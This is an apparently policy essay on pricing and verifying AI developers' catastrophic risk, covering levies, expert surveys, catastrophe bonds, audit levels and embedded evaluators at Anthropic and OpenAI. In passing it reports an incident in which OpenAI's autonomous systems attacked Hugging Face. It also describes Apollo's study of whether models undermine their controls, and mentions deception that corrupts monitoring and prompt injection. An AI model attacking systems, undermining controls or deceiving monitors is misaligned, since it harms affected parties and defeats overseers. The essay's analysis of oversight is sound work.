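Critics of the Price-Anderson Act argue that capping liability subsidizes nuclear power. If an accident caused $100 billion of damage, the industry would pay about $16 billion, and victims or taxpayers would bear the other $84 billion. Operators pay nothing for this protection. The cap leaves them no financial reason to care how far damage would exceed the limit, just as a judgment-proof company has no financial reason to care about damage beyond what it could pay.

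The industry replies that it pays for the cover the act requires. World Nuclear News' *US nuclear liability premiums adjusted* quotes the American Nuclear Society, a professional body, as saying that this protection comes "at no cost to the public or the government". In a letter to Congress, the NRC's chairman, Hanson (2021), defended the act as a way to settle victims' claims promptly and fairly. Arceneaux and colleagues calculate that US operators and their insurers would provide more money for victims than their counterparts in the next ten countries combined.

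The strongest argument for the cap is that removing it might not get victims much more money. A utility that owed $100 billion would probably go bankrupt, whereas the act makes every other operator contribute. But a government could keep the pool without the cap. The claim that the public pays nothing is true only if no accident exceeds the cap, so the cap is a subsidy, and its size depends on how likely such an accident is.

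A government that limits AI developers' liability should charge them for that protection. It could use a risk-rated levy based on the damage each developer might cause above the limit. Nuclear operators once paid an indemnity fee for this kind of protection, but the fee was not adjusted for how safely each one ran its plant.

### Why AI developers are harder to rate

Nuclear insurers rate a mature technology. Most US reactors have run for decades, and engineers broadly agree on how to maintain them. A two-year gap between INPO inspections is reasonable for a plant that changes slowly. AI changes much faster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that rate, task length would grow 64-fold in the two years between inspections.

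Nuclear inspectors can also rely on established engineering standards and a licensing regulator. An AI inspector can check whether a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities, but experts have not agreed on how much testing is enough. US law has no equivalent of a reactor licence for AI models, so if an inspector found a serious problem, there might be no agency with the power to stop the developer.

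Rivalry may be the hardest difference to overcome. When the utilities founded INPO, most sold electricity in their own territories, so their engineers could help at another company's plant without their employer losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, and much of their advantage lies in technical secrets. Few would let a rival's engineers spend two weeks examining their systems. An AI inspection body would therefore need more permanent staff, which would make it more expensive, and it would lose some of the expertise that INPO borrowed from its members.

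A small industry gives each company a bigger stake in its rivals' conduct. If five developers shared the cost of a disaster equally, each would pay 20 cents of every dollar, compared with about one cent for the owner of a single reactor. Developers would therefore have a much stronger reason than reactor owners to watch one another, but they would also have more to gain from using what they learned to compete.

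## How could a disaster that has never happened be priced?

To price an unprecedented AI disaster, a regulator has to estimate how much risk the whole industry creates, which sets the average levy, and how each developer's risk compares with the others', which sets the modifiers. A levy can work with a rough estimate of the total risk, but its safety incentive depends on ranking developers correctly.

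Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion, and each year developer A has a 0.4% chance of causing it and developer B a 1% chance. A charge equal to the expected harm would be $40 million for A and $100 million for B. If the regulator underestimates both probabilities by a factor of ten, A pays $4 million and B pays $10 million. The incentive is much too weak, but B can still save money by copying A. If the regulator gets the average right but mixes up the two developers, A pays $100 million and B pays $40 million, so A can save money by becoming as careless as B.

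### Paying experts to be honest

The disaster insurance programme that Trout proposed in 2024 would rely on a survey of experts, including the developers. A government can't pay forecasters for accuracy if the event may never happen, so Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method Drazen Prelec published in 2004 that scores experts by comparing their answers with one another.

Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the other experts will answer it. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the experts predicted. If x is the share of experts who gave an answer and y is the average share they predicted (a geometric average), everyone who gave that answer scores

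ln(x/y)

Experts earn further points for predicting the others' answers accurately.

Suppose experts are asked whether developer B has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster next year. The evidence is equally likely to be worrying or reassuring. If it is worrying, 60% of experts will privately conclude that the answer is yes. If it is reassuring, only 20% will. The experts know these percentages, but each knows only their own conclusion. An expert who has concluded "yes" therefore thinks there is a 75% chance that the evidence is worrying, and predicts that 50% of the group will say yes. An expert who has concluded "no" predicts 33%. If everyone answers honestly, the scores are as follows.

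| Evidence | Share who say yes | Average prediction | Score for "yes" | Score for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 60% | 43% | 0.34 | −0.34 |
| Reassuring | 20% | 36% | −0.59 | 0.24 |

An expert who believes the answer is yes can expect to score 0.75 × 0.34 − 0.25 × 0.59, or about 0.11, for answering yes and −0.19 for answering no. An expert who believes the answer is no can expect 0.05 for answering no and −0.28 for answering yes. Honest answers have higher expected scores because an expert's own opinion is evidence that others share it, so each expert expects their answer to be more common than the group predicts.

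This makes honesty an equilibrium, meaning each expert does best by answering honestly if the others do. An expert who expects the others to lie may do better by lying. Trout would therefore make independent experts the large majority of respondents.

Developers also have a reason to lie, because a low estimate of the risk would reduce their fees. One remedy is to make the payments for good scores very large. In the example, an expert who believes the answer is yes gains about 0.3 points by being honest. If a false answer would save a developer $1 million in fees, each point would have to be worth more than $3.3 million to make honesty the better choice.

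The other remedy is to ignore a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. Developers could still agree to report low risks, but each would be tempted to break the agreement, since reporting the true risk would raise its rivals' fees and leave its own unchanged. Trout would also fine collusion heavily and reward whistleblowers. But this remedy gives each developer a new reason to exaggerate how dangerous its rivals are, which the payments and the independent majority would also have to counteract.

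The method depends on the experts not knowing in advance how the others will answer. If everyone predicted the results correctly, every answer would score zero and experts would earn nothing extra for being honest. Trout would bar participants from running their own surveys just before the official one, but researchers already publish surveys of what AI experts think about catastrophic risk, so participants can partly predict the results.

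A more basic limit is that the scoring rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so experts who all overlook the same danger will honestly report that it is small. Independent experts also know little about any one developer's internal practices, so the survey is better suited to estimating the industry's total risk than to ranking developers. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing, although the few existing studies fit the theory.

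### Putting a price on imagined disasters

The US government already makes insurers estimate the cost of disasters that have never happened. Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which Congress created after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Treasury publishes an imaginary attack scenario each year and asks insurers what it would cost them. *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI.

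In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia, while others attack a large cloud provider with malware. The Treasury gives insurers the coordinates of the crash and tells them to assume that cloud service returns within 168 hours. Each insurer then estimates its losses and how the total would be split between itself, other insurers and the government. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. One scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion. The whole programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

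The exercise provides only part of what is needed to set a price, because the Treasury asks what a disaster would cost but not how likely it is. The exercise also covers only losses that insurers would pay, whereas an AI levy should reflect harm to people with no insurance.

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that underwriters estimate probabilities too. One group would write detailed disaster scenarios, a separate group of underwriters would price them, and both would repeat the process as they learned. In the simplest version of the model, disasters of a given kind happen at random at an average rate of λ a year and cost m on average, so the expected yearly loss is λ × m. Suppose underwriters estimate that an AI-assisted attack on the power grid would happen once in 200 years and cost $60 billion, and that an engineered pandemic would happen once in 2,000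 years and cost $1 trillion. The expected losses are $300 million and $500 million a year, so a levy covering both would need to raise $800 million a year. An estimate based only on past losses would be zero, because neither disaster has happened.

The model divides possible disasters into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Each round of scenario-writing moves some disasters from the third group into the second. The price always leaves out disasters that nobody has thought of yet, so it may be too low even if the underwriters judge every scenario correctly.

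Carpenter and colleagues argue that the process would also restrain exaggerated fears, because someone would have to estimate how likely each frightening story was. That is one reason to keep the underwriters separate from the people who write the stories. But psychologists have found that people tend to judge a detailed story more likely than a vague one, even though every added detail makes it less likely. Underwriters could make the same mistake, and they would have no record of past AI disasters to check their estimates against.

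Scenarios could help to rank developers if they explained how each disaster came about. If a scenario begins with thieves stealing a model, underwriters can ask whose security would have stopped them. The terrorism scenarios describe an attack and its results but don't cover who could have prevented it. As they stand, underwriters can use them to estimate the industry's total risk, but not to rank developers.

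### Selling the risk to investors

A catastrophe bond pays investors a high rate of interest, but they lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes them for AI developers.

To issue the bond, a developer would set up a separate legal entity to hold investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the interest, and if a disaster happened, the entity would release the money to cover the damage. Part of the interest rate would depend on a "Catastrophic Risk Index" based on independent assessments of the developer's safety practices, so the interest would work like an insurance premium adjusted for risk. The bond is a form of insurance because it buys cover, even if regulators make it compulsory.

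Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose 2% of their money in an average year and would demand an extra return of four to six times that amount. The developer would therefore pay

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the bond's value each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, they could support bonds worth roughly $350 million to $500 million in total. Reti and Weil expect that the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years, with help from regulation.

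The 2% is an assumption, so the proposal does not show how likely a disaster is. Investors' bids might, but a regulator would find them hard to interpret. A 12% interest rate could mean that investors expect to lose 2% a year and want another 10% as compensation for the uncertainty, or that they expect to lose 4% and want another 8%. AI bonds would probably need an especially high return because an AI disaster would also hurt technology shares, so investors could lose money on both at once.

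Differences between developers' bonds would be easier to interpret. If investors wanted similar compensation for uncertainty from A and B, but B had to pay a higher rate, they must think B is more dangerous. A regulator could then use bond prices to check its own modifiers. This check would be of little use if investors knew nothing about the two companies except their scores on the safety index, because the prices would then only reflect those scores, including any mistakes in them.

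Bond prices also do not reflect how bad the worst disasters would be, because an investor in a $100 million bond loses the same $100 million whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion. Investors have no financial reason to consider a catastrophe that nobody survives.

Choosing the event that triggers payment is also difficult. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorized access to a certain amount of resources, would trigger payment faster but might not correspond to real harm. If payment depended on the whole industry's losses, nobody would need to prove which developer was responsible, but each developer would have less reason to prevent its own accidents. Reti and Weil suggest putting the money into escrow when a measurable event occurs and having a court decide later whether to release it.

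### Modelling the steps that lead to disaster

A specialist insurer could break a disaster into steps and estimate how often each would happen. With this method, called a causal risk model, ranking developers can be easier than estimating their total risk.

Suppose 1,000 people a year try to use each developer's model to plan a mass-casualty attack. Developer A's safeguards fail against 2% of them and developer B's against 8%. One in 10,000 of the people who get past the safeguards carries out an attack. The yearly chance of an attack is then 0.2% for A and 0.8% for B. If there were 5,000 attempts at each company, the chances would be about 1% and 4%. The insurer's estimates would have been about five times too low, but B would still be about four times as dangerous as A. An error in the assumed number of attempts affects both developers equally, so it hardly matters to the ranking.

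An insurer could test safeguards to estimate how often they fail, before anyone is hurt. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends using such test results in place of the claims data insurers normally rely on, much as cyber insurers use the results of simulated break-ins.

The calculation is less reliable if A and B differ in ways it leaves out. A's model might be more capable, so the few people who got past its safeguards would be more likely to succeed. The steps may also be connected, since an attacker clever enough to defeat the safeguards is probably better at the other steps too. A low failure rate in this test could be irrelevant if the most likely disaster follows a route nobody has modelled, such as a failure inside the developer's own research systems.

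AI catastrophe models also mostly don't exist yet. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists them among the shared tools the insurance industry needs to build. A regulator could fund the models without waiting for an insurance market, but there is little evidence so far that they predict anything.

### What insurers did with earlier catastrophes

Insurers have had to price new kinds of catastrophe before. Trout examined their record with cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, and concluded that they cope with risks they recognize, even ones they cannot measure well, but fail badly with risks they have not thought of.

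Insurers usually measure success by the loss ratio, which is the claims they pay divided by the premiums they collect. They typically aim for 40% to 60%. A ratio above 90% suggests that they charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims.

In cyber insurance, estimates of the worst plausible loss vary widely, partly because they measure different things. A 2014 study estimated £20 billion worldwide, counting only insured losses, while a 2023 study estimated $1.1 trillion in the United States alone, counting damage to the whole economy over five years. Estimates that measure similar things are much closer. For insured losses in the United States, one study in 2019 estimated $23.8 billion and another in 2023 estimated $30 billion. Trout suggests that estimates that use the same definitions may differ by no more than a factor of ten.

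That would be accurate enough to set a levy's average rate roughly, but far too inaccurate to distinguish between two developers. Forecasts that agree can also be wrong. People in the industry still disagree about whether the worst cyber catastrophe has already happened and whether premiums allow for it.

Terrorism is the clearest case of an unrecognized risk. Before September 2001, American insurers generally included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging separately for it. After the attacks, many refused to cover it, which held up construction projects and grounded aircraft. Congress then required insurers to offer terrorism cover and promised to pay most of the losses above a threshold. Carpenter and colleagues point out that terrorism insurance is now a thriving market, although the risk seemed uninsurable in 2001.

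The government would pay for most of the damage from the largest attacks, so the success of the terrorism insurance market does not show that insurers learned to price them. For many such losses, the Treasury would have to recover its money through surcharges on commercial insurance policies. Businesses that had taken precautions would pay those surcharges too, just as careful banks had to help cover the losses from Silicon Valley Bank's failure.

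Even when insurers recognized the risk of a pandemic, they often refused to cover it. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, many American insurers excluded losses caused by viruses from policies that pay businesses for lost income. When COVID-19 closed those businesses in 2020, the exclusions left the losses with the businesses rather than their insurers.

Trout's distinction is useful, but it is easier to apply after a disaster, when an insurer that has suffered a large loss may be tempted to say that nobody could have thought of the risk. AI disasters probably include both kinds. Cyberattacks and engineered diseases are already widely recognized, so a regulator could try to price them. For unrecognized dangers, it could only add a margin to every developer's charge. Trout would also require insurers to search systematically for new threats, as the terrorism programme does, so that fewer remain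 unrecognized.

### What insurers will cover now

In 2026 more than 60 American insurers applied to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS. State regulators had approved over 80% of the requests from subsidiaries of large insurers, according to a news report in April. Most existing policies don't mention AI and probably still cover AI losses, but that could change as businesses renew them.

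A small specialist market is moving the other way. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using insurers' public statements. Some insurers say they cover losses from AI systems that make things up or become less accurate over time, and others offer help after a fraud that uses faked video. The contracts may cover less than these statements suggest. Specialist policies usually pay no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer, according to CSIS.

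Most of this cover is for businesses that use AI. Developers face much larger risks and can insure only a small part of them. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement that its insurance did not fully cover. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has warned investors a catastrophic incident could cost more than insurers can cover.

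Insurers are holding back mainly because they lack reliable data on past incidents, as EconoFact notes, and because they fear that a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. Three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80% of business uses of AI, so a defect in one model could affect customers in many industries on the same day. An insurer can usually rely on most of its customers not having accidents in the same year, but not if they all depend on the same software.

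A regulator therefore has no market price to copy. But a government can survive pricing mistakes that would ruin an insurer. An insurer that charges too little may be unable to pay its claims, so it adds a large margin for uncertainty or refuses to sell the policy. A government that sets a levy too low collects less money and gives developers too weak an incentive to reduce risk, but it has not promised to pay anyone, so it can start with its best estimate and correct it later. It would lose this advantage if it used the levy to sell developers an indemnity, as in Trout's 2024 programme.

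### The argument from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers can tell safe AI developers from dangerous ones. They base this on cyber insurance, where insurers have struggled to measure how secure a particular customer is and have relied on things they can check easily, such as its size and industry. They expect insurers to price AI companies the same way.

CSIS reaches a similar view of cyber insurance. The market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still never found a way to verify customers' security that would let them make customers safer rather than just charge them more. AI insurers would have to find one in much less time.

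Trout largely accepts this, but replies that crude prices would still restrain activity. Competition may be pushing developers to release products too quickly and too widely, in which case slowing them down would be valuable in itself.

Trout's reply is a good defence of charging developers something, but not of charging them different amounts, which is the most important point for a risk-rated levy. A crude price would amount to a flat levy, so B could cut its bill by training less but not by testing more carefully.

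Trout's other reply, that insurers can still require particular precautions, is more helpful. Cyber insurers often require multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in more than one way. AI insurers might require defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads. A levy could offer a fixed discount for each such precaution, much as Michigan's insurers did for safer fuel tanks, though an AI regulator would have far less evidence about which precautions matter.

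### When developers and regulators disagree

Even a well-designed tax may fail if developers and regulators disagree about the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) shows this in an economic model and concludes that staged testing and approval would work better than Pigouvian taxes.

In the model, a developer has a new AI product that might harm people who don't use it. The developer can release it to everyone at once, or test it on a limited number of users and then decide whether to release or withdraw it. A test with more users is more likely to reveal how harmful the product is, but it also causes more harm in the meantime.

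Taxing harm after it happens works if the developer and the regulator agree about the risk. Suppose each user would pay $50 for the product, and the regulator expects each user to cause $80 of harm to other people, but an optimistic developer expects only $20. If the developer has to pay for the harm afterwards, it expects to earn $30 per user and releases the product, although the regulator expects society to lose $30 per user. A tax of $80 per user in advance would stop the release, whatever the developer believed.

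The tax in advance fails at the testing stage. An optimistic developer expects good test results followed by a profitable release, so testing seems more worthwhile to it. In the model, a test on m people has a probability of (m/κ)^α of revealing how harmful the product is. Here κ is the number of people needed to be certain of finding out, and α, which is less than 1, determines how quickly the probability rises with the size of the test. The developer's preferred test size, up to a maximum of κ, is

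m = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α))

where N is the number of households and Λ is the expected benefit of learning the answer divided by the cost of exposing one more person. If α is 0.5, a developer whose Λ is twice as high will test on four times as many people. A single tax rate would reduce the size of every developer's test, but it could not make all of them the right size. The regulator could in theory correct the tax for each developer's beliefs. But developers would then pretend to be more pessimistic than they were, because the correction would charge pessimists less.

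Alternatively, the regulator can limit the size of the test according to its own beliefs. Once the results are public, it either approves the product for everyone or orders the developer to withdraw it. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, because every developer in the model wants to test on at least as many people as the regulator allows.

That last step works only because the model assumes that no developer is more worried than the regulator. Several other assumptions also matter:

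- The model treats the regulator's beliefs as the correct standard for judging what is best. If the optimistic developer were right, strict limits would keep a useful product from the public.
- The developer and the regulator do not change their beliefs after learning that the other disagrees.
- The tax is a fixed amount per user. A tax that took all the revenue of any developer that chose the wrong test size would work as well as the limits, but it would really be a rule enforced by a fine.
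- Withdrawing a product stops the harm. If a release cannot be reversed, testing loses its value in the model and the regulator should simply permit the product or forbid it. A developer that publishes its model for anyone to download is in roughly this position.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) assumed that the developer suffers from the harm as much as any household does. Their May 2026 revision also allows for a developer that does not suffer at all, and the main result still holds. They add that taxes on actual harm can work well if developers know much more than regulators, the two mostly agree about the risk, and courts can make developers pay. If developers cannot pay for all the damage, upfront charges and approval rules become more attractive.

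The result is a good reason not to rely on a levy to decide when a dangerous product is ready for release. It is much less relevant to modifiers, because the developer in the model decides only how many people to expose and cannot spend money on product safety. A discount for safety work might influence even a developer that thinks a disaster is impossible, since it would owe the levy whatever it believed.

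## How could an outsider check a developer's safety practice?

An outsider can check whether an AI developer keeps its safety promises, but only with access to its systems, records and staff. The inspectors now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI see what those companies agree to show them. Even a thorough inspection would not establish how much the developer's precautions reduce the chance of a disaster.

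### What a rating could rest on

The table lists five kinds of evidence an inspector could use to set a modifier. The last column is based mostly on reasoning, because there has been no AI catastrophe to learn from.

| Evidence | How easy it is to observe | Link to lower risk |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and staffing | Easy, from accounts and payroll | Weak, because a company can spend money badly |
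| Written procedures | Easy, since large developers publish many of them | Weak unless staff follow them |
| Security controls | Fairly easy, because testers can try to break in | Direct for theft of a model, weaker for other dangers |
| Model test results | Harder, because testers need skill and access | Good for the dangers tested, unknown for others |
| Incidents and near misses | Hardest, because the developer usually learns of them first | Direct evidence of failure, but rare |

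Of a developer's safety practices, security is the most directly linked to preventing harm. Someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's safeguards, so making theft harder lowers the risk of disaster. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), thieves have already taken research from at least two frontier developers.

Test results depend on when the test happens. Outside testers have usually examined a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

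An AI regulator could use near misses the way nuclear insurers use abnormal events. But a developer that monitors its systems closely will find more of them. One that reports ten near misses in a year may be safer than one that reports none, so an inspector also has to know how hard each company looked.

### What an audit could certify

Brundage and colleagues propose "frontier AI auditing", in which independent experts use confidential information to verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. They want auditors to judge the whole company, because accurate findings about one system can give a false picture of the developer. For example, a developer may guard its public chatbot well but place fewer restrictions on an internal research model. It may also protect its customers' accounts but leave its training servers exposed, or change a safety filter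 the week after the auditor leaves.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | Time and access | What it could certify | What it would miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, some internal documents | Standard tests found no sign of a particular danger | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
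| 2 | Months; test logs, computing records, staff interviews, models with safeguards removed | The developer ran its tests as described and followed its own release rules | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years; full access to models, decisions and internal messages on safety | The developer has no undisclosed large training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
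| 4 | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | The developer is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that auditors could already work at level 1 and could reach level 2 by mid-2026. They guessed that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

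A levy would need at least a level 2 audit, because it charges a whole company and a level 1 audit mostly describes one system. A levy would also give developers more reason to deceive auditors than a voluntary scheme does. At levels 1 and 2, auditors assume that the developer isn't actively deceiving them. That assumption is reasonable when a developer has invited them in to improve its reputation, but less so when developer B could save $36 million a year by looking like developer A.

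Cost is a smaller obstacle. Auditing A and B at $5 million each would take $10 million of the $84 million they pay between them.

Two of the paper's other recommendations would suit a levy well. The first is that an auditor should assume the worst if a developer refuses access without a good reason. Under a levy, that could mean applying the highest modifier. The second is that each certificate should list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, and lapse when they change. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, examine new training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically.

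### Inspectors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Existing law mainly gives inspectors documents to check. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, lets developers design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence about those practices, and it gives government bodies a role in verifying the disclosures. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) concluded that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating developers and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state also has to settle basic matters such as how detailed a developer's safety framework must be.

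Developers have begun to admit inspectors voluntarily. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team of six has company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

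In November, METR published its first results from this closer access, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work, interviewed roughly fifteen employees and took no payment from Anthropic. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

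In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to reveal that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know about the redactions but cannot check the reasoning.

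METR also disagreed with Anthropic on one point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If crossing such a threshold raised a developer's levy modifier from 0.6 to 1, a developer with a standard charge of $40 million would owe another $16 million. Both the developer and a court would want to see the evidence that the threshold had been crossed.

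OpenAI's programme is narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, the company named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own subject:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts.
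- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a kind of training that rewards a model for success at tasks.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, remarks that this looks much like contract work.

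Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce accepts no payment and controls the rest of its report, but it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because some of the worst dangers may arise before a model is released. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings, and a levy could require developers to show them to the regulator too.

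Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may reveal that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objects that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that such assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

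Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any powers it has. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR has since contradicted Anthropic in public, which is some evidence of independence. But voluntary access is a poor basis for a levy, because a developer that expected a bad rating could withdraw it. Bank examiners have legal powers so that banks cannot shut them out in this way.

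A levy also needs ratings that are comparable across companies, which separate agreements with different assessors will not produce. The best example so far is the exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, so that it could assess the risks from AI agents used inside each company.

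### Could a public scorecard set the charge?

A government could avoid negotiating access by using grades that are already published. The best known are in the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−.

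The panel worked from public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, so a developer could improve its grade by publishing more, without working more safely. Publishing more may still be worth encouraging. The letter grades are also coarse. If the modifier were 0.8 for a C+ and 1.5 for a D, two companies with the same $40 million standard charge would owe $32 million and $60 million, although nobody had inspected either.

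Scorecards don't always agree, either. In July 2025, the non-profit SaferAI scored Meta and Google DeepMind almost equally on risk management, at 22% and 20%. In the same month, the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind a C− and Meta a D. Both assessments may be reasonable, since they measure somewhat different things, but a company charged millions more because of one would cite the other. A regulator could sensibly use public grades to decide which developers to inspect first, but should base the charge on the inspection.

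### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Banning fees that depend on the result only partly solves this, because the auditor may still want to be hired again. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat required the plants with the most potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment, which they describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants for a new system, and the others kept hiring their own auditors.

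Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers revisited some of the plants and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the true figure was 59%. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited then reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The same auditing firms were more honest under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors.

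The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show whether random assignment, central payment or repeated measurements mattered most. But it is strong evidence that the old arrangement corrupted the reports and that a government could largely fix it without replacing the auditors. It also shows that payers respond to more accurate inspection, even when the rules stay the same.

AI auditing has not yet solved this problem. METR took no money from Anthropic for its November assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but both auditors still depend on the developers for access. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in a developer they audit and limit how much an audit firm earns from any one client. At level 3, they would require someone other than the developer to pay for the audit.

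A levy could pay for audits of developers' safety practices. The regulator could collect the charge, assign accredited auditors to developers at random and send a second team to repeat part of the work. The main difficulty is the small number of qualified auditors. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and many other experts own shares in AI companies. Random assignment would help less if only three or four organizations could do the audits.

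### Licensed verifiers or insurers

Several proposals would leave AI inspection to private organizations. Under the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's proposal for "regulatory markets", the government would set safety goals and license private regulators, and developers would have to buy oversight from one of them. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, proposed a similar system of "private governance". Supporters expect these private organizations to understand the technology better than a government agency would and to update their standards faster.

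AI Frontiers describes how lawmakers had taken up these ideas by July 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers to audit their risk management. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets a state department approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court without giving them full immunity. A California bill that would have offered developers a shield from liability failed.

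Gabriel Weil objects that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit-rating agencies competed for business from the companies whose securities they rated, which encouraged generous ratings. Supporters reply that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Weil answers that a government agency with enough expertise to catch lenient verifiers would hardly need verifiers.

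Weil would have liability insurers check developers' safety practices, because insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk. An insurer could hire the same specialists as a verifier, so the dispute is about whom the specialists would answer to. The product-testing company Underwriters Laboratories, for instance, began in 1894 with the support of fire insurers who wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for its tests, but Weil argues that this works only because the people at risk are mostly the manufacturers' customers, which is not true of AI.

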